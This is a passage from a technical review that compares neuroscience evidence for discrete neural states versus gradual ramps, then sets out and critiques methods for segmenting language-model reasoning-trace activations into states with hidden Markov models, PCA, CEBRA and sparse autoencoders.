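In an infinitely large network, these patterns would be permanent. In a finite network, they end because the total activity of a cluster fluctuates. Mazzucato and colleagues simulated 5,000 neurons, of which 3,600 belonged to clusters. With 30 clusters, each would contain 120 neurons. If these fired independently at 20 spikes per second, a cluster would produce an average of 48 spikes in 20 ms, with a standard deviation of about 7, or 14% of the mean. For a cluster of 12,000 neurons, the same calculation gives 4,800 spikes and a standard deviation of 1.4%. In the small cluster, a large enough dip sometimes ends the activity and lets another cluster become active.

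In the simulations of Mazzucato and colleagues, a stimulus reduced the number of distinct firing rates per neuron, usually to two. They then tested this prediction in the rats and found the same effect. Clustered networks also reproduce the drop in trial-to-trial variability that a stimulus causes in cortex, but this is weak evidence for the networks because theorists developed them partly to explain that drop.

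Lang and colleagues built a similar network with 14 clusters, eight of which represented the four tastes, the two indicated sides and the two actions. They connected the taste clusters to the side clusters, and the side clusters to the action clusters. The order of the states in their simulation therefore follows from the design and is not independent evidence for the order in the mice. The network was more useful for explaining an odd earlier result, that silencing gustatory cortex during the delay impaired the mice's choices while silencing it during tasting did not.

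Since a plain transformer has no such loops within a layer, this argument for discrete states does not carry over to it.

### Steps and ramps in parietal cortex

The main dispute over single trials concerns the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex whose neurons fire before eye movements to particular places. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which drift together to the left or right, and reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. Averaged over trials, the firing rate of neurons that represent the chosen target rises gradually, and it rises faster when more dots move together. Most researchers took this gradual rise as a sign that the neurons add up noisy evidence until the total reaches a bound, a process called drift-diffusion.

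The average does not justify that conclusion, because sudden steps can produce the same ramp. Suppose a neuron's rate jumps from $r_0$ to $r_1$ at a random time, and let $F(t)$ be the probability that the jump has happened by time $t$. The average rate over many trials is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r(t)] = r_0 + (r_1 - r_0)\,F(t).$$

If a neuron's firing rate jumps from 10 to 40 spikes per second on each trial, at times spread evenly between 200 and 700 ms, the average across trials rises in a straight line. At 450 ms the average is 25 spikes per second, a rate that never occurs on a single trial. Stronger motion could steepen the ramp by making the jumps happen earlier.

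Averages also hide other differences. In *The Encoding of Decision Difficulty and Movement Time in the Primate Premotor Cortex*, Martinez-Garcia, Insabato and colleagues (2015) found 66 neurons whose average rate rose as a decision became easier. They point out that an easier decision could raise the average by making a neuron switch to a high rate earlier, reach a higher rate after the switch, or switch on a larger share of trials.

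Latimer, Yates and colleagues therefore compared steps and ramps on single trials in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (2015). They selected 40 LIP neurons that clearly distinguished the two choices and ramped on average. In their ramping model, the firing rate follows a random walk with a steady drift until it hits an upper bound. In their stepping model, it stays at an initial level and then jumps once, at a random time, to a higher or lower level. The stepping model described 31 of the 40 neurons better under a criterion that penalises extra flexibility. There was strong evidence for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in six.

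The variance across trials also helped distinguish the two models. When every trial jumps in the same direction, the variance of the rate is $(r_1-r_0)^2F(t)(1-F(t))$, which rises and then falls once most trials have jumped, whereas the variance of an unbounded random walk keeps growing. In the recordings, variance decreased when strong motion pointed away from the neuron's target. The stepping model captured this much better, explaining 40% of the pattern of variance, while the ramping model did worse than a constant would have.

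Latimer and colleagues cautioned that they had analysed neurons one at a time. Different neurons might step at different moments on the same trial, so the population could ramp even if no single neuron did.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, argued that the comparison was unfair because the stepping model could place its jump anywhere in the trial, while the ramping model had to start at a fixed time. From the monkey's accuracy, they estimated that it used the evidence for 70 to 310 ms of a trial that lasted 500 to 1,000 ms, and it could have started using the evidence at a different moment in each trial. A neuron that fires at 30 spikes per second produces about two spikes in 70 ms, far too few to show whether its rate rose gradually or all at once.

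Their other main argument, which does not depend on any model comparison, comes from a different experiment. Monkeys saw a series of shapes, each of which counted as a certain amount of evidence for one target, and LIP neurons raised or lowered their firing by graded amounts after each shape. If each neuron made only one jump per trial, later shapes should have had less effect on average, since the neuron would more often have jumped already, but the effect did not diminish. This is good evidence against a single step, though the evidence in this task itself arrived in pieces.

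In their *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, Latimer and colleagues replied that these points were interesting but not relevant to their finding, which concerned how well two standard models described a set of spike trains. This is a fair defence of the statistics, but it gives up much of the broader claim, because the original comparison cannot establish that the neurons step if a better ramping model might fit as well.

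Zoltowski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics*, replaced Poisson spiking in both the stepping and ramping models with a more realistic description. Stepping still described more neurons than ramping. They then gave the ramping model a baseline above zero and an output that flattens at high values. With these changes, ramping described roughly as many neurons as stepping.

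The added baseline lets a falling ramp level off above zero, much like the low state in the stepping model, and the added flattening of the output lets a rising ramp level off at the top, like the high state. If the underlying variable also moves quickly between these levels, both models produce much the same spikes. The best-fitting model changed for some neurons because the ramping model had become more flexible, with no new data.

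### Recording the whole population on one trial

Spikes from one neuron are too sparse to settle the question, so researchers tried to record many neurons together. This was hard in LIP. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains that neurons representing the same place are not grouped together there, so an electrode with a few contacts rarely records several of them.

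Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, used new high-density probes to record between 54 and 203 neurons at once in two monkeys. They reduced the activity at each moment to a single number, a weighted sum over all the neurons. They fitted one set of weights to straight ramps, which might favour a gradual signal. But the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variance, gave similar traces without assuming ramps. A plain average of the neurons that represented one target also gave similar traces.

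On single trials, the signal wandered up and down while the traces from different trials spread apart. Its variance and correlation from one moment to the next were close to those of diffusion. On trials where the monkey took at least 670 ms to respond, the signal's value before 550 ms predicted both the choice and the response time, increasingly so over time. The value at 550 ms accounted for much of what the earlier values predicted, as expected if the signal is a running total.

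Variance and correlation are weaker evidence against steps than they may seem. Imagine a signal $x$ that starts at zero and makes one jump of size $\Delta$, up or down with equal probability, by time $t$ with probability $F(t)$. For two times $s < t$, compare its covariance with that of diffusion:

$$\text{steps: } \operatorname{Cov}(x_s, x_t) = \Delta^2 F(s), \qquad \text{diffusion: } \operatorname{Cov}(x_s, x_t) = \sigma^2 s.$$

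If the jump is equally likely at every moment in the interval, $F(s)$ is proportional to $s$ and the two formulas agree. Steinemann and colleagues ran this analysis on trials with very weak motion, where jumps in both directions would be about equally common. Telling the two processes apart requires looking at the distribution of values, because a stepping signal has three levels, blurred by noise, while a diffusing signal fills the range between them. The wandering traces and the graded responses to shapes are therefore better evidence for gradual change in LIP than the match in variance.

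Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, avoided choosing between two fixed models. They analysed neurons in the premotor cortex of two monkeys that judged whether a checkerboard had more red or green squares. In their model, a single continuous variable $x$ moves through a landscape $\Phi$ under the influence of noise:

$$\dot{x} = -D\,\frac{d\Phi(x)}{dx} + \sqrt{2D}\,\xi(t)$$

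Here $\xi(t)$ is random noise and $D$ sets its strength. The decision ends when $x$ reaches the boundary for left or right. Each neuron has its own curve that converts $x$ into a firing rate. The fitting procedure estimates these curves and the landscape from the spikes, and the landscape can take any smooth shape. A nearly even slope towards each boundary would mean gradual accumulation, and a well with a barrier on either side would mean waiting and then a sudden escape.

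For nearly all of the 184 neurons with a successful fit, the landscape sloped almost evenly from the starting point to the correct choice, with one barrier on the way to the wrong choice. Correct decisions therefore developed smoothly, while errors required noise to push the activity over the barrier, as in the two-well picture of metastability. Easier checkerboards gave a steeper slope and a higher barrier. Neurons with very different average responses followed the same variable, each through a different curve, so the shape of one neuron's response is a poor guide to whether the population jumps.

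The gradual signal in LIP may also depend on the task. In the standard experiment, monkeys use a single eye movement to report both when they have decided and what they have decided. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) separated the two reports by training monkeys to make one eye movement when they had decided and another later to show their choice. They found distinct but coordinated representations instead of a single signal.

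### Silencing cortex before and after a decoded transition

All the evidence on steps and ramps so far is observational. In *Impact of precisely-timed inhibition of gustatory cortex on taste behavior*, Mukherjee, Wachutka and Katz (2019) ran an experiment to test whether a decoded transition affects an animal's behavior. A rat that tastes bitter quinine opens its mouth wide to expel it, a movement called gaping. Earlier studies had found that activity in gustatory cortex changes abruptly, between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the taste, from reflecting what the taste is to reflecting how pleasant it is. Gaping follows 0.2 to 0.3 seconds later. If the transition triggers gaping, disrupting the cortex before the transition should delay gaping, and disrupting it afterwards should have no effect.

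The researchers gave five rats a light-sensitive protein that suppresses neurons under laser light. They recorded 244 neurons over ten sessions. They either left the laser off or turned it on for half a second, starting 0, 0.7 or 1.4 seconds after the taste. The early and middle pulses delayed gaping by about 0.25 seconds on average. The late pulse had almost no effect and did not stop gaping that had already begun.

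The middle pulse provided the crucial comparison because it always came at the same time after the taste, but the transition preceded it on only some trials. An HMM was unlikely to give stable fits with so few trials of each type, so Mukherjee and colleagues used a simpler model with exactly two change points per trial. They found that the transition preceded the middle pulse in 92 of 168 quinine trials. The laser did not delay gaping on those trials, but it delayed gaping by more than half a second on the others.

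This comparison has a weakness, because a trial with a late transition would probably have late gaping even without a laser. This effect certainly exists, since trials with early transitions had gaping 0.3 seconds earlier than the average trial without a laser. To check whether it explained the delay, Mukherjee and colleagues looked at only the slowest 31% of trials without a laser, which had no gaping before 1.2 seconds. Even these had earlier gaping than the 45% of laser trials without an early transition. In another check, leaving out the 20 of 168 trials in which the late pulse arrived before the transition removed 95% of that pulse's small effect.

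The experiment shows that the decoded moment separates a period when the cortex influences gaping from one when it does not. It does not show that the change is abrupt, because abruptness is built into the change-point model. A quantity that rises smoothly and triggers gaping when it crosses a threshold would give the same result, and Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that their data could fit a network with thresholds. They also disrupted the activity without replacing it with a particular pattern, which does not meet the fourth requirement for an operating regime, that imposing the state produces the behaviour it predicts.

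*Perturbation of amygdala-cortical projections reduces ensemble coherence of palatability coding in gustatory cortex* (Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence about abruptness. In four rats, the researchers used a laser to silence only the fibres that reach gustatory cortex from the amygdala, a region involved in judging what is pleasant. The transition to the pleasantness pattern became less abrupt. If the abruptness came entirely from the method of analysis, silencing one input should not have reduced it.

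### Which tests persuaded neuroscientists

When Lang and colleagues randomly reassigned their trial labels, the decision-related states disappeared. But when they shifted each neuron's spikes in time separately, or moved whole segments of activity to different times, new HMMs found nearly as many task-related states as before, and only the states' order in time was lost. The number of meaningful states is therefore weak evidence for the original sequence, and the case for that sequence rests on the timing.

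More convincing evidence comes from detecting firing-rate changes without the HMM. Mazzucato and colleagues looked for sudden changes in each neuron's firing rate separately, then measured whether these changes coincided with the HMM's switches more often than in 100 shuffled versions of the data. Several neurons tended to change together at a switch. This supports the timing of the switches, although a fast but continuous change shared by several neurons could produce the same result.

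Comparing one stepping model with one ramping model settled little. Shadlen and colleagues pointed out that in Latimer and colleagues' own simulations, data from a diffusion process could produce evidence for stepping. Recordings of whole populations of neurons had more effect. The editors of the journal *eLife*, in their assessment of *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, described single-trial dynamics as a subject of intense debate and called the new evidence for drift-diffusion convincing. In *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, Talluri and Nienborg (2024) compared the advance to watching a whole flock of birds turn after studying one bird at a time.

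Evidence for ramps in LIP does not count against steps in gustatory cortex, where the timed-inhibition experiments took place. Whether activity steps or ramps can differ even within one area. Shadlen and colleagues accept that parietal neurons can step when a monkey quickly plans an eye movement to a visible target, but expect ramps when the monkey has to gather evidence over a longer period.

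## How to run the segmentation on a reasoning trace

After the model finishes its trace, the researcher runs the prompt and the whole trace through it again and saves the activations. This second run gives the same activations as the first, apart from rounding, and avoids slowing down generation to save them. The researcher must then turn the activations into a sequence that an HMM can describe, and most of the choices in this step can create or hide states.

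### Tokens or layers as time

Two directions through the activations could serve as time. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls them horizontal and vertical. A horizontal trajectory stays at one layer and follows the newest token as the model writes, while a vertical trajectory follows a single token up through the layers. Regimes in a reasoning trace lie along the horizontal direction. The vertical direction also suits an HMM poorly because it has only 28 steps in a model like Qwen3-0.6B, and because each layer has its own weights, so there is no reason to expect the same transition probabilities at layer 5 and layer 20.

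The distinction matters because mathematicians already use "metastable" for something that happens along the vertical direction. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat each token as a particle on a sphere and each layer as a moment in time. Their simplest model has attention but no feed-forward layers or trained weights, and token $i$ moves according to

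$$\dot{x}_i = P_i\left(\frac{\sum_j e^{\beta \langle x_i, x_j\rangle}\, x_j}{\sum_j e^{\beta \langle x_i, x_j\rangle}}\right),$$

where $P_i$ keeps the token on the sphere. Each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, in which similar tokens count for more, and $\beta$ sets how much more. The tokens quickly gather into a few clusters, which merge much more slowly.

Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues proved in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) that well-separated groups stay apart for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$. In their simulation of five tokens, two clusters formed by about time 9 and lasted until about time 356. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) describes similar long-lived clusters when each token can attend only to earlier ones, as in a language model.

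Such clusters also appear in real networks. *Part 1* of a blog series on metastable token clusters found them in GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT, both trained and untrained. In an untrained ALBERT, nearly all the tokens had collapsed to one point by about layer 3, and training slowed this collapse. A follow-up, *transformers resist their own architecture*, counted about 50 clusters in each trained model, and roughly half of the tokens belonged to a cluster.

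None of this is evidence about regimes over a trace, because a token cluster is metastable if its members stay together from layer to layer. Suppose the digits in a trace form one cluster and the commas another, from layer 10 to layer 20. Both clusters persist across those layers, but the activations at layer 15 switch clusters every few tokens. The same limit applies to an experiment in *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025), which displaced activations in Llama 3.1 8B. In the early layers, the activations moved back towards their original path, but that path ran through the layers at a single token.

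### Which moments to sample

If you fit an HMM with a few states to every token, it may just sort tokens into types, such as numbers and function words, because much of the change from one token to the next comes from the words themselves. Regimes change much less often. If one lasts ten sentences of 20 tokens each, its self-transition probability is 0.995 per token.

Harrasse and colleagues instead take the activation at the last token of each sentence, where attention can draw on the whole sentence. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) does the same. Keeping one activation per sentence also saves space, since a DeepSeek-R1 trace of 2,773 tokens and 124 sentences gives only 124 vectors per layer.

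Carson and Reisizadeh support this choice by showing that activations move much further between sentence ends than between neighbouring tokens, but this is a weak argument because any signal that drifts will move further over a longer interval. They also discarded steps in which the activation moved less than a fixed threshold, to remove jitter. Keeping these steps is better, because stretches with little movement provide much of the evidence for or against states persisting.

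Taking activations at sentence ends also has a problem, because nearly all of those tokens are punctuation marks. Some transformers produce a few extremely large values, called massive activations, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that these occur almost exclusively at the first token and at delimiters such as periods and newlines. An HMM could easily fit a separate state to these outliers. One way to check for this is to repeat the analysis using activations from the last word before each punctuation mark.

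Averaging over all the tokens in a sentence avoids relying on one token, but the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. Harrasse and colleagues found that averages gave less distinct states and worse predictions of the next activation. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used sparse features (explained below) to predict properties of a reasoning step. Features aggregated over the step did better than features from its last token on all seven measures, with 67% accuracy instead of 61% in predicting whether a step was logical, for example. The two comparisons used different features and criteria, so it makes sense to try both methods.

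Fixed windows of, for example, 20 tokens are the closest equivalent of a physiologist's time bins, and they avoid the uneven length of sentences. The windows must not overlap, because overlap creates correlations that an HMM would fit as persistent states. If a new 20-token window starts every ten tokens, neighbouring averages share half their tokens and have a correlation of 0.5 even when the tokens are independent.

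The traces also have to be long. Carson and Reisizadeh collected about 9,800 traces with roughly 40,000 transitions between sentences, or about four transitions (five sentences) per trace. That is hardly enough for a state to persist, end and return, so such data can show states recurring across traces but not within a single trace.

### Layer and scaling

Harrasse and colleagues recommend a layer somewhat above the middle. They chose layer 22 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 28 of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B and 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They argue that early layers do not yet represent the problem, while the last layer mostly represents the next token. At the end of a sentence, the next token is the first word of the following sentence, so states from the last layer might mainly separate sentences that begin with "So" from those that begin with "Wait". Carson and Reisizadeh used the last layer. Harrasse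 and colleagues also used it in their detailed comparison of datasets, despite their own argument.

Harrasse and colleagues confirmed their choice of layers by showing that persistence was sustained there and transitions were far from random. This is circular as a test of whether persistent states exist, because the most favourable of several dozen layers will look good partly by chance. Researchers should fix the layer in advance or choose it using problems excluded from the final analysis, and they should also report results from the neighbouring layers. Pooling several layers in one fit is a mistake, because Fernando and Guitchounts found that activations grow with depth, so the HMM would probably separate the layers.

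The coordinates then need to be on a similar scale. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) finds the extreme values of LLaMA2-7B in just two coordinates, 1415 and 2533. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), a token with massive activations can reach hundreds or thousands of times the level of other tokens. Even a much milder imbalance can let one coordinate dominate the variance. If one of 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have 1, that coordinate accounts for 71% of the total variance.

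The usual remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This can fail when rare spikes inflate the standard deviation. Suppose a coordinate normally has a standard deviation of 1 but jumps to 1,000 at one position in a thousand. Its overall standard deviation is then about 32, so standardising shrinks its ordinary variation to 3% of the intended size. Removing or capping the spikes first is safer.

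Dropping the first token is only sometimes enough. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the share of variance that lies along the single direction with the most variance. Dropping the first token lowers this share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but only from 92% to 88% in Pythia-160M, another small model. The share is worth computing before any fit, because if one direction still holds most of the variance after scaling, the HMM will probably just divide that direction into pieces.

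### Reducing the dimensions with PCA

Each Gaussian state has a mean and a covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. In $d$ dimensions the covariance has $d(d+1)/2$ separate entries, or 8,390,656 per state for activations of 4,096 numbers and 820 per state in 40 dimensions. In the full space, a covariance estimated from fewer than 4,096 vectors can't be inverted, and the Gaussian density can't be computed without the inverse. Even in 40 dimensions, four states have 3,440 mean and covariance entries to estimate. A trace of 124 sentences supplies 4,960 numbers, so the model has to be fitted to many traces together.

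Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest way to reduce the number of dimensions. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Each activation becomes a list of its positions along the leading directions. PCA ignores the order of the data, so it doesn't favor components that change slowly. Carson and Reisizadeh kept 40 components, which held about half of the variance. When they fitted their four-state model without the projection, its $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) on held-out data was 0.60 instead of 0.74. They suggest that the model without the projection fitted noise.

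PCA can discard important directions because it keeps only those with the most variance. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), a linear classifier could tell from the activations of a model fine-tuned in two stages which stage an input belonged to, but the two groups overlapped completely along the first two principal components. PCA could hide operating regimes in the same way. If an HMM on 40 components finds nothing, that is evidence only about those components, so it is worth repeating the fit with 20 and 80.

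### How CEBRA can manufacture persistence

CEBRA, which Schneider, Lee and Mathis developed for neural recordings, trains a neural network, the encoder, to turn each recorded vector into a shorter one, called an embedding. Harrasse and colleagues trained their encoder on pairs of sentences, to place neighbouring sentences from the same trace (positive pairs) close together and distant sentences from the same trace, or sentences from different problems (both negative pairs), far apart.

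Write $g_t$ for the embedding of sentence $t$, scaled to length 1, $g_+$ for its positive partner and $g_-$ for a negative one. Training minimises the contrastive loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(g_t \cdot g_+/\tau)}{\exp(g_t \cdot g_+/\tau) + \sum_{-} \exp(g_t \cdot g_-/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Take $\tau = 0.5$ and a single negative. If the positive and the negative both have a similarity of 0.5 to $g_t$, the loss is 0.69. Raising the positive's similarity to 0.9 and lowering the negative's to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.18.

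This training can create persistence in two ways. First, a large enough encoder can memorise the training traces and place neighbouring activations together even if they have nothing in common. Second, the loss rewards the encoder for keeping whatever changes slowly, such as the topic or the position in the trace, and discarding whatever changes fast. A slow component with 1% of the variance in the activations could dominate the embedding, and the HMM would then find long-lasting states. Measuring persistence on new problems would reveal the first effect but not the second, which also occurs on new problems.

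Harrasse and colleagues tested whether pairing neighbouring sentences had inflated persistence by retraining the encoder with random, non-adjacent sentences from the same trace as positive pairs. Persistence fell by 0.08 on average in the base models, which had no special training in reasoning, and by 0.03 in the models trained to reason. The largest drop was from 0.74 to 0.50. Pairing neighbours therefore created some of the apparent persistence, more so in the base models, but the reasoning models still had higher persistence in all 12 comparisons. However, random pairs from one trace still train the encoder to give sentences from the same trace similar representations, so a state could last simply because the problem stays the same.

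In another control, they shuffled the sentences before fitting the switching model, and persistence fell sharply. But they kept the embeddings from the encoder trained on the original order, so shuffling would have destroyed the persistence whether it came from the language model or the encoder. A better control shuffles the sentences before training the encoder and fits the HMM in the same shuffled order, so that any remaining persistence comes from the method.

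Harrasse and colleagues also give a mathematical criterion for when CEBRA should lead to better predictions than PCA. It held in 16 of 24 cases for reasoning models and 4 of 16 for base models. However, the derivation compares upper limits on the two prediction errors, which does not establish which error is smaller. PCA is the better starting point because it cannot favour persistence. In their comparison, the states from PCA were markedly less persistent than those from CEBRA. Either CEBRA recovers real states that PCA misses, or it adds persistence of its own, and the comparison does not show which.

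### Gaussian and autoregressive states

Once the activations are reduced to vectors $y_t$ of real numbers, the simplest emission distribution is a Gaussian for each state. It replaces the Poisson distribution in $e_k(y_t)$, and the rest of the forward and backward passes stays the same. Each Gaussian state corresponds to a region of the reduced space, so one can check directly whether the regions are separated.

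Autoregressive states can model some drift that would make a Gaussian model switch states, but in 40 dimensions each one adds a matrix of 1,600 numbers. The two published models are autoregressive HMMs in the terms used earlier, because both compute the low-dimensional vector directly from the activations. Carson and Reisizadeh call theirs a switching linear dynamical system (SLDS), and Harrasse and colleagues call theirs a switching dynamical system. A full SLDS is worth the extra work mainly when the measurements are noisy.

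It makes sense to fit the Gaussian model first, then the autoregressive one, each with one state and with several. The one-state fits are simple null models, and later sections use stricter ones.

### Counts of sparse features

A sparse autoencoder offers a closer analogue of spikes. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation $a$, it computes the strengths of the features as

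$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wa + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then rebuilds $a$ from $s$. During training, a penalty on the total strength keeps most of the features at zero for any given token. A feature often has a recognisable meaning, and, like a neuron, it is silent most of the time.

Each sentence can serve as a time bin, with a feature's count being the number of tokens at which it is active. If sentence $t$ has $m_t$ tokens, the expected count $\lambda_{nk}\Delta$ in the Poisson model becomes $\lambda_{nk}m_t$, where $\lambda_{nk}$ is now a rate per token. Without this correction, long sentences would look like a separate state with high rates for every feature. The Poisson model is only approximate here, since a feature can be active at most $m_t$ times and often stays active for several tokens in a row.

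The larger problem is the assumption that features are independent within a state. If two features always occur together and each favours state B by a factor of 4, the model counts the evidence twice and favours B by a factor of 16. With hundreds of overlapping features, nearly every posterior probability will be close to 0 or 1, whether or not the states are distinct. Dropping rare features and merging those that nearly always occur together reduces the problem.

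The dictionary may also be unstable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia-160M activations from different random seeds. On one measure, their top 50 features overlapped by only 4%, but this rose to 86% after the first principal component was removed. A segmentation based on an unstable dictionary will change with the seed, so at least two dictionaries are needed to check for this.

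Yang and colleagues argue that single tokens are too small a unit for studying reasoning, so they train an autoencoder on whole steps. Its features capture what a step adds to the preceding text and predict the step's length far better than token features do. But the encoder is a separate small language model that receives the text of the trace, not the activations of the model that generated it. An HMM on these features would therefore segment the text, which is useful for comparison but can't replace segmenting the activations.

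### Held-out problems, restarts and the number of states

The test set should consist of whole problems, never random sentences or traces, because neighbouring sentences have similar activations and different traces for one problem share names, numbers and methods. With 100 traces for each of 60 problems, as in *The Shape of Overthinking*, a random split of the traces would almost certainly put every problem in both the training and test sets. The scaling, principal components, CEBRA encoder and sparse features must also be fitted or chosen using only the training problems.

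Each trace is a separate sequence, so the HMM's forward pass has to restart for each one. Joining traces end to end creates false transitions where one trace meets the next. In Carson and Reisizadeh's data, joining them would add about 9,800 false transitions to the 40,000 real ones.

You can choose the number of states by fitting models with every number from 1 to about 12, using many random starts for each, and comparing the fits by BIC and by the likelihood of the held-out problems. Because the numbering of the states is arbitrary, comparing two runs requires first finding the pairing of states that makes their decoded sequences agree most often. If the best few runs have almost the same likelihood but divide the traces differently, the data do not determine the states.

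The number of states should be selected using the same model that will do the segmenting. Carson and Reisizadeh arrived at four states by fitting a mixture model to the errors of a single linear rule. A mixture model ignores the order of the data, so their four groups are kinds of error, which may not persist over time.

As with spike trains, extra copies of a state can lower the measured persistence, and Harrasse and colleagues derive the size of the drop. Suppose every state has a self-transition probability of 0.9 and one of them occupies half of the trace. If that state splits into two equal copies and the chain moves between them at random, the average self-transition probability falls from 0.9 to 0.675. Persistence is therefore comparable between two models only when the number of states is the same, and preferably the comparison is repeated over a range of state counts.

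The first fit should leave out any prior that favours persistence, for the same reason it should leave out the floor in the sticky model. Harrasse and colleagues report that removing their prior made almost no difference, but this is little evidence about priors that favour persistence. Although they describe theirs as encouraging persistence, their equation adds the same constant to every entry of the transition matrix, which pulls each row slightly towards equal probabilities. A prior that favoured persistence would add more to the diagonal entries.

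### Decoding with and without the future

Posterior decoding with both the forward and backward passes is suitable for describing a finished trace, but not for claims about prediction, because the state assigned to sentence 10 may depend on sentence 11.

The effect can be large. For example, suppose a signal is near 10 or near −10 at each step, at random, with noise of standard deviation 1. Past values don't help predict the next one, so the best forecast from them has an $R^2$ of zero. But a decoder that uses the next value to identify the state can then "predict" that value with an $R^2$ of 0.99.

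Carson and Reisizadeh define the state probabilities in their forecasts as depending only on activations up to the current sentence, but write that they computed these probabilities by forward-backward inference, which normally also uses later activations. If they used both passes, their forecasts were based partly on the values they were supposed to predict. Forecasts should use only the forward pass, then apply the transition matrix once to get the state probabilities for the next sentence.

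In one experiment, Harrasse and colleagues altered a model's activations while it was writing, so they had to decode its states live. Every 20 tokens, they computed the embedding and chose the state with the nearest average embedding, reasoning that the forward-backward probabilities were unavailable. However, the forward pass can still be run during generation, and it takes very little computation with a handful of states. Choosing the nearest average ignores the transition matrix, the shape of each state and, in an autoregressive HMM, the direction of movement. Sampling every 20 tokens also applies the encoder mid-sentence, although it was trained only on sentence ends.

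Live decoding uses the scaling, projection and HMM parameters stored from the training problems, and updates the forward probabilities at the end of each sentence. The estimate will lag behind a switch, as it did in the example with two neurons. Waiting one or two more sentences before assigning a state makes the assignment more reliable, but by then the model may have switched to another state. It helps to measure this trade-off on held-out traces by counting how often the live state agrees with the one from the full trace and how many sentences late live decoding detects each switch.

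## The case that reasoning models switch between discrete states

The argument for discrete states is mainly about predicting activations. If a model works in distinct modes, its activations should follow different rules at different times, so several rules with switches between them should forecast the next activation better than a single rule. Training a model to reason should change the number of modes or how long they last. The modes should also match recognisable steps, such as calculating and checking. Carson and Reisizadeh tested the forecasts on eight models with no special training in reasoning. Harrasse and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to reason and intervened on the activations.

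Studies of the text alone give some reason to expect such modes. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) divides the reasoning of frontier models into units and labels each as an episode, such as analysing, implementing or verifying. On the HLE benchmark, analysis and implementation tended to continue from one unit to the next. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) clusters reasoning steps using a numerical summary of their token embeddings, and models moves between clusters as a Markov chain. However, this summary accumulates over the trace, so neighbouring steps share much of their input, which alone could make a cluster persist.

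### Four linear rules instead of one

Carson and Reisizadeh gave their models questions from benchmarks of arithmetic, common sense and factual knowledge. They first fitted a single linear rule that predicted the activation at the end of each sentence from the activation at the end of the previous sentence, which gave an $R^2$ of 0.51. The rule's errors formed several clusters, which they took as a sign of separate modes. They then fitted a switching model with four states in 40 dimensions, which reached an $R^2$ of 0.68 on held-out traces.

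Another comparison isolates the effect of the states better, because both models use the same 40 dimensions. The four-state model scored 0.74 and the one-state model 0.58. Keeping the four states but replacing each state's rule with a constant step, which ignores the activation's current position, lowered the score to 0.35. Most of the predictable movement therefore depends on where the activation currently is, and switching between states adds a smaller amount.

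Even that smaller amount is uncertain, because the decoder may have used later activations to assign states, which can improve a "forecast" even when the signal has no discrete states. For example, suppose a single linear rule explains half of the variance of a one-dimensional signal and the rest is Gaussian noise. If the decoder assigns positive errors to state 1 and negative errors to state 2, and each state has its own offset, $R^2$ rises from 0.50 to 0.82. The effect would be smaller in 40 dimensions, because splitting the errors along one direction doesn't reduce them along the others. But the one-state model can't benefit at all, so the comparison would still favour switching by an unknown amount.

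The filter that removed small movements is another possible explanation for the groups in the errors. If movements along one direction follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10, dropping everything between −10 and 10 removes 68% of the data and leaves two separate groups. This matters less in thousands of dimensions, where few movements are small in every direction at once, but Carson and Reisizadeh do not report how many transitions they removed.

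They also don't explain how they combined the eight models. Activations in Gemma-2B have 2,048 numbers and those in Llama-2-70B have 8,192, so the same projection cannot apply to both. If they reduced each model's activations separately and then pooled the results, some of the four states could correspond to different models. Such a state would look perfectly persistent, because each trace comes from a single model.

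The study is weakest on persistence because its traces are so short. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the four states are phases such as breaking down a problem, combining results into an answer, exploring, and looping in failure, but they give neither the fitted transition probabilities nor a systematic comparison with the text to support this.

### Applying the rules to other models and tasks

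If the states reflect general features of reasoning, rules fitted to one set of traces should work on others. To test this, Carson and Reisizadeh fitted the four-state model to one language model on one benchmark and applied it to other models and benchmarks. When fitted to Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it had an $R^2$ of 0.73 on the same model and benchmark, 0.65 on StrategyQA and 0.62 on CommonsenseQA. The latter two test very different knowledge from GSM8K. The $R^2$ fell to 0.48 for Mistral-7B on GSM8K and to 0.28 for Phi-3-Medium on questions about everyday physics.

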